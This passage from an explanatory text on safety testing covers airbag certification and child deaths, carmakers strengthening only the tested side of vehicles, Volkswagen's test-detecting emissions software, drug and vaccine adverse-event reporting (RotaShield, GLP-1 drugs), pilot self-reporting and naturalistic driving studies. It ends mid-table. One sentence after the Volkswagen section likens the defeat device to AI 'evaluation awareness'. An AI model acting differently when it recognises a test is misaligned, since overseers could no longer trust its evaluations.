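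That ratio is badly misleading for children. In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers but only 164 passengers, and it knew of 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. Kahane compared deaths caused by first-generation airbags with all deaths in frontal crashes at the seats that had them, from 1990 to 2003. In otherwise survivable crashes, airbags killed 78 drivers, about 0.3% of the 29,361 who died, and 146 children aged 12 and under, or 42% of the 351 who died.

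Researchers had already revealed the danger in the early 1970s, in tests that simulated airbags hitting out-of-position children. NHTSA weighed the risk against the expected benefit and concluded in 1980 that airbags would, on balance, protect small children. Its most likely mistake was underestimating how often children would be close to the bag when it fired. That frequency is the first factor in the formula for expected harm, and no crash laboratory can measure it. The certification test used only dummies of average men, so it gave manufacturers no reason to reduce the force for smaller people.

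From 1995 NHTSA campaigned to get children into the back seat, and in 1996 it required stronger warning labels. Carmakers wanted to make airbags weaker but doubted that weaker ones would pass the barrier test with unbelted dummies. In March 1997 the agency let them use a sled test instead, which slowed the dummies over 125 milliseconds, much more gently than a barrier crash would in a typical 1990s car. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99% of new vehicles used this option, and the peak pressure of their airbags was 13% lower on average.

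NHTSA had first run 89 laboratory tests to forecast what weaker bags would do. Kahane later checked the outcome in crash records.

| Deaths among | Forecast from the tests | Crash records up to 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children hit by an airbag in a survivable crash | 44% fewer | 83% fewer |
| Unbelted drivers | 0.04 to 0.6% more | 5% more (could be chance) |
| Belted drivers | 0.3 to 2.7% more | 5% fewer (could be chance) |
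| Unbelted adult and teenage passengers | 1.9 to 15.6% more | 7% fewer (could be chance) |
| Belted adult and teenage passengers | 0.3 to 1.6% fewer | 5% fewer (could be chance) |

The fall in child deaths is hard to dispute. Kahane compared old and new airbags in the same calendar years, so the general move of children to the back seat doesn't explain it, although families with older cars may have differed from families with newer ones. Most of the forecast effects on adults are too small for crash records to confirm or refute. But the records do rule out a large increase in driver deaths, since the change for drivers as a whole was between 5% fewer and 4% more. The extra force that helped cars pass the old test seems to have saved few adults, if any, and to have killed a number of children.

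In 2000 NHTSA changed the test again. From 2003 manufacturers had to phase in airbags that stay off when a child is in the seat, or inflate gently. The unbelted test went back to a real barrier, but at 25 mph and with dummies of a small woman as well as an average man. By the end of 2008, investigators had not confirmed any child's death from an airbag in a vehicle of model year 2004 or later, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. The new airbags were not the only reason. In crash data from three states, the share of children up to age three riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, before these airbags existed.

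### A stronger driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, runs crash tests and publishes the ratings. In 2012 it added a small-overlap test, which simulates a car clipping a tree or pole with its front corner. The car hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its width at 64 km/h (40 mph) (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*). IIHS always struck the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger.

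Thirteen manufacturers responded quickly by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating. IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one was rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the Toyota RAV4, where the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, the door's hinge pillar tore off.

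Those two vehicles had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but still did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side. The differences in the remaining three were small. Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, because the steering column and pedals need bracing on one side, and results vary a little between runs of the same test.

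IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older moderate-overlap test, which covers 40% of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries with right-hand-drive cars run that older test on the opposite side, so a company that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the results are what one would expect if carmakers had strengthened only the parts that would be hit in a test.

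The driver-side improvements were still real, and IIHS had encouraged companies to start there if it meant helping more drivers sooner. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten earned a good rating, one acceptable and two marginal. AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that none had a poor or marginal structure, and that the main remaining fault was inconsistent airbag protection in five of them. The comparison with the SUVs is rough because these were different models, but carmakers could evidently protect the passenger's side better once a rating depended on it. Only crash records can show whether better crash ratings mean fewer deaths.

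### Software that detected the test

Volkswagen's diesel scandal was about air pollution. It matters here because the company's cars could tell when they were on test.

To certify a car's emissions in the United States, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published second-by-second schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule makes results comparable between cars and laboratories. Because it is published, every manufacturer also knows in advance exactly how the car will move during the test.

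The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road instead. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable analysers to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering highways, city streets and a mountain road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third exceeded the limit only on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

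California's regulator also ran the two worst cars through the standard laboratory test, and both passed, with emissions at roughly half the limit or less. Cold starts, when a diesel normally pollutes most, could not explain the high emissions on the road, because the engineers had begun their road tests with warm engines. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic. Hills clearly made some difference, since the second car met the limit on flat highway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

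The two high emitters were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The cars had been passing those tests for about six years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

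Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the method in *How They Did It* by reading the code in the engine computers. The software compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distances it would cover in known test schedules. It kept the emission controls fully on while the drive matched a known schedule, and cut them back once the drive departed from all of them. A version for the Passat from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. The team found such a device in 406 of the 924 software versions it managed to analyse, according to the count quoted in jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017). Many versions can belong to one model, so this isn't the share of cars affected.

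A car with this software was about as likely to pass the laboratory test as a car that met the standard without it. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore close to 1, and a thousand passes would have been no better evidence than one. Small samples are a much milder problem, because more testing fixes them. AI researchers have a similar worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

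The EPA had long required checks on cars that customers already owned, but these didn't help at first because they used the standard laboratory schedules, which the software could detect. They could catch only other problems, such as a catalyst that wore out early. NHTSA's practice of buying test cars from dealers is also limited. It stops a company from submitting a specially prepared car but does nothing about a trick built into every car the company sells.

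A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to its confirmatory tests to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. It reserved the right to use any driving pattern a car might meet in normal use, so a manufacturer could no longer know the whole test in advance. There is some evidence that this works. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed emissions software in diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups, and it credited the expanded testing with revealing the problem. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder also tested five of these vehicles in the laboratory and on the road, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*.

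The European Union went further and made a road test part of the approval of new models from September 2017. Work on the test had begun before the scandal. ICCT (2014) had assembled road measurements from 15 diesel cars, over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and most of the European data came from members of the group that was drafting the new rules.

Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests. In the laboratory, the second Volkswagen emitted 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and repeat runs typically differed from that by about an eighth. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, it averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a typical variation of 0.21. With that much variation, a regulator needs either many more trips or a looser limit, and the EU at first allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU's road test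 also covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a manufacturer could still write software that cuts the emissions controls outside that range. But the range includes far more of ordinary driving than a half-hour schedule on rollers does.

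## Reports sent in by doctors, patients and pilots

Even a road test covers only the measurements and days that the tester chose. Doctors, patients and pilots can report anything that worries them, including harms that nobody designed a test for. Their reports also leave out a great deal, and nobody knows exactly how much.

### One report, from the clinic to the database

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts a new diabetes pill and develops jaundice three weeks later. Her doctor stops the pill, finds no viral hepatitis and sends the FDA a MedWatch form with her age and sex, the drug and dose, the dates, her other medicines and what happened. The doctor only has to suspect that the pill caused the jaundice. If the patient had complained to the manufacturer instead, the company would have had to report her complaint to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction was serious and not on the label.

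The report joins millions of others in the FDA's database. Staff translate "turned yellow" into a standard medical term, so that a search for jaundice will find it, and they look for duplicates, since the doctor, the patient and the company may all report the same case. A safety analyst then reads the account for clues about the cause. If the jaundice cleared up when she stopped the pill and came back when she tried it again, that would be strong evidence that the pill caused it. The pill would be a less likely cause if she was also taking another medicine known to damage the liver.

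One well-described case can be persuasive, but analysts usually want several. The FDA sends its reports to the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. An analyst there might find that a case reported to the FDA resembles two from Japan and one from Spain. Drug-safety specialists call such a pattern a signal, meaning that it suggests a hazard and needs further study.

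### Most side effects go unreported

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies had looked for side effects independently, in hospitals and general practices, and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. The median estimate was that 94% had gone unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

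Multiplying every count by about 17 corrects for under-reporting only if 94% of cases go unreported. If 82% do, the right multiplier is under 6, and if 98% do, it is 50, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases.

Estimated reporting rates for single reactions vary just as widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national scheme. In Australian studies, doctors had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction.

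A doctor would notice a patient's skin coming off, so the Canadian doctors must mostly have failed to blame a drug or failed to send the form. With milder reactions, many doctors probably never suspect the drug. In a survey of 132 Finnish health professionals, described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 38% admitted they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said they would have done so if they had suspected any. A simpler form would help people who suspect a reaction but don't report it, but it would do little for those who never suspect one.

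### Why a count of reports gives no rate

The number of reports depends on at least four things:

**reports = users × (background rate + extra rate caused by the drug) × share reported**

Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and the FDA receives 60 reports of an illness among them. The drug may be harmless, if one person in 1,000 gets the illness every year anyway and doctors reported 6% of those 1,000 cases. But if the illness is rarer, the drug may have caused 500 cases on top of 100 that would have happened anyway, with doctors reporting 10% of the 600. To tell which is true, the FDA needs information from outside the reports about the background rate and the share of cases that doctors report.

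Companies usually know roughly how much of a drug they have sold, so the number of users is often the easiest of the four to estimate. The share of cases that get reported is harder to estimate because it changes over time. A news story or a warning from a regulator can prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored, including some from months earlier that they now suspect the drug caused. The number of reports then jumps even though the drug is no more dangerous.

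### Comparing shares of reports

Analysts can partly get round the missing numbers by asking whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. This is disproportionality analysis. It starts from a table like this one, with invented figures:

| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New pill | a = 25 | b = 475 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

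The proportional reporting ratio is

**PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]**

Liver failure accounts for 25 of the 500 reports on the new pill, or 5%, and for 1% of the reports on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. A common rule flags a drug and a reaction for review if at least three reports link them, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

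The PRR can be calculated without the number of users, and general under-reporting cancels out. If doctors reported twice as many reactions of every kind, all four numbers would double and the PRR would still be 5. But anything that changes one number and not the others can distort the result. In the table below, the pill's true risk of liver failure is the same in every row.

| What happens | a | b | c | d | PRR |
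| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 25 | 475 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 5.0 |
| News coverage triples reports of liver failure on the pill | 75 | 475 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 13.6 |
| The pill also causes nausea, which brings 2,000 more reports | 25 | 2,475 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0 |
| An older drug brings 4,000 more reports of liver failure | 25 | 475 | 5,000 | 99,000 | 1.0 |

In the nausea row, a second side effect makes the pill look safer for the liver, so a low PRR is weak evidence of safety. The table also would not show confounding. If doctors mostly give the pill to people whose livers are already failing, the PRR will be high even if the pill is harmless. And a regulator that screens hundreds of thousands of drug-reaction pairs will flag some by chance. A high PRR is therefore a reason to read the reports, but does not by itself show that the drug caused the harm.

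### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Each year in the late 1990s, it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 20, and worldwide it killed about 600,000. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine in the United States, on 31 August 1998.

In the trials, intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it, had occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), these figures came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield. The CDC later estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so about one would be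 expected among those 7,000. As a precaution, the label listed intussusception, and doctors were to report side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run together.

By 2 June 1999 VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004). This comparison is similar to the PRR but cruder, and the request on the label probably inflated it. By 7 July there were 15 reports. Investigators phoned doctors and parents for details and found that X-rays or similar images had confirmed every case. Eight infants had needed surgery, and one had lost 18 cm of bowel, but all recovered.

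CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, then compared the reports with what chance would produce. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the weeks following each dose added up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 infants would have fallen ill in the week after a dose without the vaccine causing any cases. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than expected by chance, so the count taken at face value showed no sign of harm.

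The reports were still worrying, partly because VAERS receives only some of the cases that occur, so the true number could have been well above 15. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched VAERS reports against two other studies and estimated that the system had received 47% of cases. Some of those reports probably arrived only after the scare became public, so the share received by early July was probably lower.

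The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and the CDC's list of cases shows that all 12 illnesses began on days three to seven. Doctors are more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that soon follows it, so some clustering would appear even if the vaccine were harmless. That bias doesn't explain well why none of the illnesses began in the first two days, but the gap fits a live vaccine virus that takes a few days to multiply in the gut.

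Early results from two studies also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. Among infants at the health organisation Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times normal, but the estimate rested on so few cases that anything from 0.7 to 50 times was plausible. The rate of cases in the week after vaccination was similar in Minnesota. The CDC did not regard any of this as proof, but rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. On 16 July 1999 it recommended postponing the vaccine until November.

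The number of reports in VAERS then rose more than sevenfold, after vaccination had largely stopped. By the end of the year it had 112 cases that had begun before mid-August, and medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them. Publicity had mostly prompted reports of real cases that had been missed, though some of them would have happened without the vaccine.

To find out how many, researchers in 19 states ran a case-control study. They matched 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 without it and compared how many in each group had recently had the vaccine. Because the researchers looked for the cases themselves, it didn't matter whether a doctor had suspected RotaShield. Iskander and colleagues report a 37-fold risk on days three to seven after the first dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6 to 110. A separate study of 463,277 children in managed care put it at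 30-fold. Because these figures apply to only a few days and the illness is rare, the extra risk came to between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants.

The researchers also considered whether the vaccine had only brought forward cases that would have occurred later. If so, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases than other infants afterwards, but from three weeks after vaccination the two groups had the same risk. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

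VAERS worked well here because the illness was distinctive, came soon after the vaccine and affected about one infant in 10,000. Reports are much less useful for illnesses that develop slowly or are already common. The painkiller rofecoxib, for example, caused additional heart attacks among users who would have had many without it.

### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield failed. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial that Merck then designed to test for intussusception. It enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and half of them received a placebo. Staff phoned or visited the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants, so under-reporting, the main weakness of VAERS, was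 close to zero.

Even with 60,000 infants, the planners expected only about eight cases of intussusception if the vaccine was harmless. The trial would stop early if cases among vaccinated infants significantly outnumbered those in the placebo group. At the end, the data also had to rule out a risk more than ten times normal, so if there were eight cases, no more than four could be among vaccinated infants. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85 to 91% chance of triggering an early stop, compared with 6% for a harmless one.

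The vaccine RotaTeq passed its trial. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative reports that the measured risk was 1.6 times that of the placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. A competing vaccine, Rotarix, also passed a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

The trials were big enough to detect a risk as high as RotaShield's, but not a much smaller one. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used health records covering 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000. At that rate, there would be about half an extra case among the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites studies in five countries that put the extra risk from RotaTeq and Rotarix at one to six cases per 100,000. That is far below RotaShield's risk, and both vaccines stayed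 in use because they prevent so much severe disease.

### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 drugs mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. Doctors first used them for diabetes and later for weight loss. When the FDA approved Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound for weight loss, their labels warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour because older weight-loss medicines had raised that concern. The diabetes versions had no such warning, and pharmaphorum's *FDA seeks changes to GLP-1, flu shot labels* notes that the weight-loss versions had none in Europe either.

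In 2023, reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking weight-loss drugs led the FDA to investigate. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a Reuters count of 265 such reports on these or similar drugs since 2010.

That number means very little without a background rate. In national surveys, about one American adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. A million people taking a harmless drug for a year would therefore include around 50,000 with such thoughts, and doctors would need to report only about one in 200 of them to produce 250 reports. People with obesity or diabetes also have higher rates of depression than average, and doctors who have read the warning are more likely to connect a patient's suicidal thoughts to the drug. None of this shows that the drugs were safe, since some of the reports could still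 reflect a real effect.

The FDA first found no link in the clinical trials, but each trial contained so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, 60,338 of them on a GLP-1 drug. Patients on the drugs had no higher risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression, anxiety, irritability or psychosis than patients on placebo (FDA, 2026). Because the trials were randomised, earlier depression among patients on the drugs is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

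But weight-loss trials have often excluded people with recent serious depression. The FDA therefore also used insurance claims, through its Sentinel system, to compare 1.16 million people who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found that self-harm was no more common among the GLP-1 users. Comparing these groups was a sensible way to limit confounding, since everyone in both had diabetes and needed a new drug. But the results are weaker evidence about people who take the drugs only to lose weight, and insurance claims record only self-harm that led to treatment, so they miss private thoughts of self-harm.

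Together the two studies are fairly convincing, because it is unlikely that both missed a large effect. The FDA's notice doesn't give the upper limits of its estimates, so it isn't clear how large an increase could have gone undetected. On 13 January 2026 the agency asked the manufacturers to remove the warning, two and a half years after it began investigating.

The reports themselves showed some of the difference between this signal and RotaShield's. Intussusception is rare, shows up on an X-ray and had occurred within a particular few days after vaccination, whereas suicidal thoughts are common, can begin at any time in months of treatment, and are known to doctors only if patients choose to mention them. An analyst in 2023 would have been right to investigate the GLP-1 reports, but also to think it much less likely than in RotaShield's case that the product was the cause.

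### Pilots who report their own mistakes

A pilot who reports descending too early may be admitting to breaking the rules, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting somebody else's product. After TWA Flight 514 crashed near Dulles, the FAA opened its own reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon decided to let NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, receive and process the reports, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA in April 1976.

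The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a breach in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine a pilot who reported the breach to NASA within ten days or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the breach was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

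According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. Many of the analysts are former pilots or controllers, and they may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then return the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove everything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database. These measures persuade pilots to admit mistakes, but they also make the accounts hard to check, because nobody can ask the reporter further questions once the report is anonymous.

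Many hazards can be fixed after a single report, without knowing how often they cause errors. In 2023 ASRS passed on a report that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA compared the charts, found the discrepancy and arranged to correct it. By the end of that year NASA had sent out 7,436 alerts of this kind from about 2.07 million reports.

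The reports are a poor guide to how often anything happens. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold rise over decades in which fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer. Reports rose because reporting became easier and more accepted. Between 2019 and 2020 the yearly total fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The immunity also skews which events get reported, because it gives pilots a reason to report straying from an assigned altitude but not a faulty radio.

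Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* recounts NASA's caution that its reports are voluntary and that it is hard to tell from them how common a problem is. The FAA says such reports generally shouldn't be used to work out distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. It adds that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

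### A survey that tried to measure rates

NASA also tried to measure the missing rates. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years, but fatal accidents were too rare to show quickly whether a new measure was helping. So NASA set up the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of pilots that ran from April 2001 to December 2004.

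The interviewers chose pilots from the FAA's register rather than waiting for them to come forward. They asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in a recent period, usually the last 60 days, and how many times events such as a bird strike or an abandoned take-off had happened. In principle this solves the two main problems with ASRS. A pilot with nothing to report is as likely to be interviewed as one with a grievance, and the hours and flights make it possible to calculate event rates. The survey reached 29,882 pilots, 25,105 of them in its airline part, and about 80% of those asked agreed to take part.

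NASA at first withheld the survey results over concerns that they would upset travellers and hurt airline profits, according to an Associated Press report quoted by NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency. The Associated Press also reported that the project cost $11.3 million and that the survey showed near collisions were far more frequent than anyone had recognised. NASA released an edited version of the data at the end of 2007 and asked the National Research Council to assess the project.

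The council's committee approved of the basic idea and of the trained interviewers, but it found serious faults in the execution:

- The sample had too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones.
- Some questions were vague, and others asked for things a pilot could hardly know without an investigation after the flight, such as where smoke had come from.
- The answers mixed very different kinds of flying, and nobody could link an event to the type of aircraft involved.
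- A substantial share of the answers above zero were implausibly large, and many pilots had rounded their figures.

Implausible answers distort estimates most when events are rare. If 1,000 pilots report 20 engine failures in total, and an interviewer types 22 instead of 2 for one pilot, the estimated rate doubles. The committee thought that checking answers during the interview and asking pilots to consult their logbooks would have prevented many of these errors. It recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends.

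GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), from the US Congress's audit office, was less critical. The auditors judged that NASA had planned the survey by accepted methods and shown that the approach could work, but that a new survey would need a better sample and a plan for the analysis. They also pointed out that several pilots could report the same event. A near collision between two airliners, each with two pilots, could appear up to four times, which would inflate a national total unless corrected. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, the survey's designers insisted that the data were good and ready for analysis.

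Some of the committee's difficulties came from NASA's editing rather than the survey. To protect the pilots' identities, NASA had grouped the answers by year and the flight hours into bands, and the committee never saw the originals. The committee also acknowledged that constant biases would largely cancel out when comparing one year with the next. The survey might therefore have been better at tracking changes than at measuring how dangerous flying was. But NASA's editing doesn't explain the implausible answers, which are reason enough to distrust the claim about near collisions.

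NASA had planned to extend the survey to controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, but never did. In January 2007 it handed an online version to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, which had no plans to run it permanently in its original form.

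## Continuous recording of ordinary use

NASA's survey relied on pilots' memories for both mishaps and hours flown. Cameras and flight recorders capture both as they happen, including the uneventful hours that nobody would report. Researchers can then divide failures by exposure to get a rate, and compare the moments before a failure with ordinary use.

Investigators need to compare failures with ordinary use because a common habit will precede many failures even if it is harmless. Suppose the radio was on before 60% of crashes. That is a reason to suspect the radio if drivers normally have it on only 20% of the time, but not if they have it on 60% of the time. Someone who studied only the crashes couldn't tell which was the case.

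### Cameras in 3,500 drivers' cars

The largest study of this kind in cars is the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), in which people drove their own cars wherever they would normally go. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers at six sites in the United States. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*, most volunteers took part for one to two years, and the equipment recorded more than 35 million miles.

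The drivers knew about the cameras, which may have made them more careful. *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, a study that used similar equipment, cites evidence that people soon get used to it and drive much as usual. But drivers who agree to be recorded may differ from those who refuse.

Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, analysed 905 crashes from SHRP 2 that caused injury or property damage. According to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, they left out 628 "low-risk tire strikes", such as clipping a kerb. The 905 crashes amount to one per 39,000 miles. RAND's estimate for all US driving, which allows for unreported crashes, is about one per 260,000 miles. Much of the gap probably comes from light bumps that only a camera would record.

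### Working out an odds ratio

Because 35 million miles of video was too much to watch, analysts coded only what each driver was doing in the six seconds around the start of each crash and in nearly 20,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving. They chose the ordinary clips at random, in proportion to how much each person drove, so the clips measure exposure, meaning how often drivers did each activity.

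Dingus and colleagues compared each risky activity with what they called model driving, in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. They didn't publish the counts behind their estimate for talking on a hand-held phone. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reconstructed them from a slightly later version of the database:

| | Talking on a hand-held phone | No secondary task |
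| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | a = 34 | b = 235 |
| Ordinary clips | c = 626 | d = 9,420 |

A secondary task is anything a driver does besides driving. The odds ratio is the odds that a driver was talking before a crash, divided by the odds that a driver was talking in ordinary driving:

**odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)**

Here the odds are 34/235, or 0.145, before a crash and 626/9,420, or 0.066, in ordinary driving, so the odds ratio is 2.2. Because crashes are rare, this means a crash is roughly 2.2 times as likely during a minute of talking as during a minute with no secondary task. Dingus and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.1, where 1 would mean no difference.

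The same method gave much higher figures for some other behaviour. Drivers who were visibly angry, sad or crying had nearly ten times the risk of a crash, and drivers well above the speed limit had about 13 times the risk. Activities that took drivers' eyes off the road more than doubled the risk. Interacting with a child in the back seat seemed to lower it. The interaction itself is unlikely to improve anyone's driving, but parents may drive more carefully with a child in the car.

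A behavior that raises crash risk only modestly can still cause many crashes if it is common. The drivers were doing some secondary task in 618 of the 905 crashes and in 10,247 of 19,732 ordinary clips, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0. If secondary tasks really do double the risk, and drivers do them about half the time, they account for about a third of the crashes.

The estimates also depend on how researchers group behaviour. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* splits the single figure of 12.8 for speeding into 5.4 for breaking the speed limit and 71.5 for driving within the limit but too fast for the conditions. The second figure needs some caution, because an analyst who has just watched a car slide off a wet road is more likely to decide that it was going too fast than one who watches the same car get round the bend.

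A crash test can't produce any of these numbers because it begins with the collision, whereas SHRP 2 shows what leads up to one. But SHRP 2 provides little evidence about how crashes kill, because it recorded no fatal ones. At the average US rate, only about 0.4 deaths would be expected in 35 million miles of driving.

### The dispute over talking on a phone

In driving simulators, people talking on a phone react more slowly when the car ahead brakes, even if the phone is hands-free. Strayer (2017), in *Is the Technology in Your Car Driving You to Distraction*, attributes this to attention being withdrawn from driving. Drivers may have their eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel but still not take in what matters for safety.

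Most studies of real driving have not found the extra crashes that this would suggest. Young pooled seven earlier estimates and got a ratio of 0.69, so drivers seemed to crash less while talking. The ratio of 2.2 from SHRP 2 was much higher, and Young set out to explain why.

Young mainly objected to the comparison group. In 18 of the 34 crashes that involved talking, the driver was also doing something else, such as reaching for an object. But Dingus and colleagues had compared these drivers with drivers who were only driving. Any risk from the other tasks therefore counted as a risk of talking. The table shows how the estimate changes with the comparison group.

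| Drivers who were talking | Compared with | Talking crashes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
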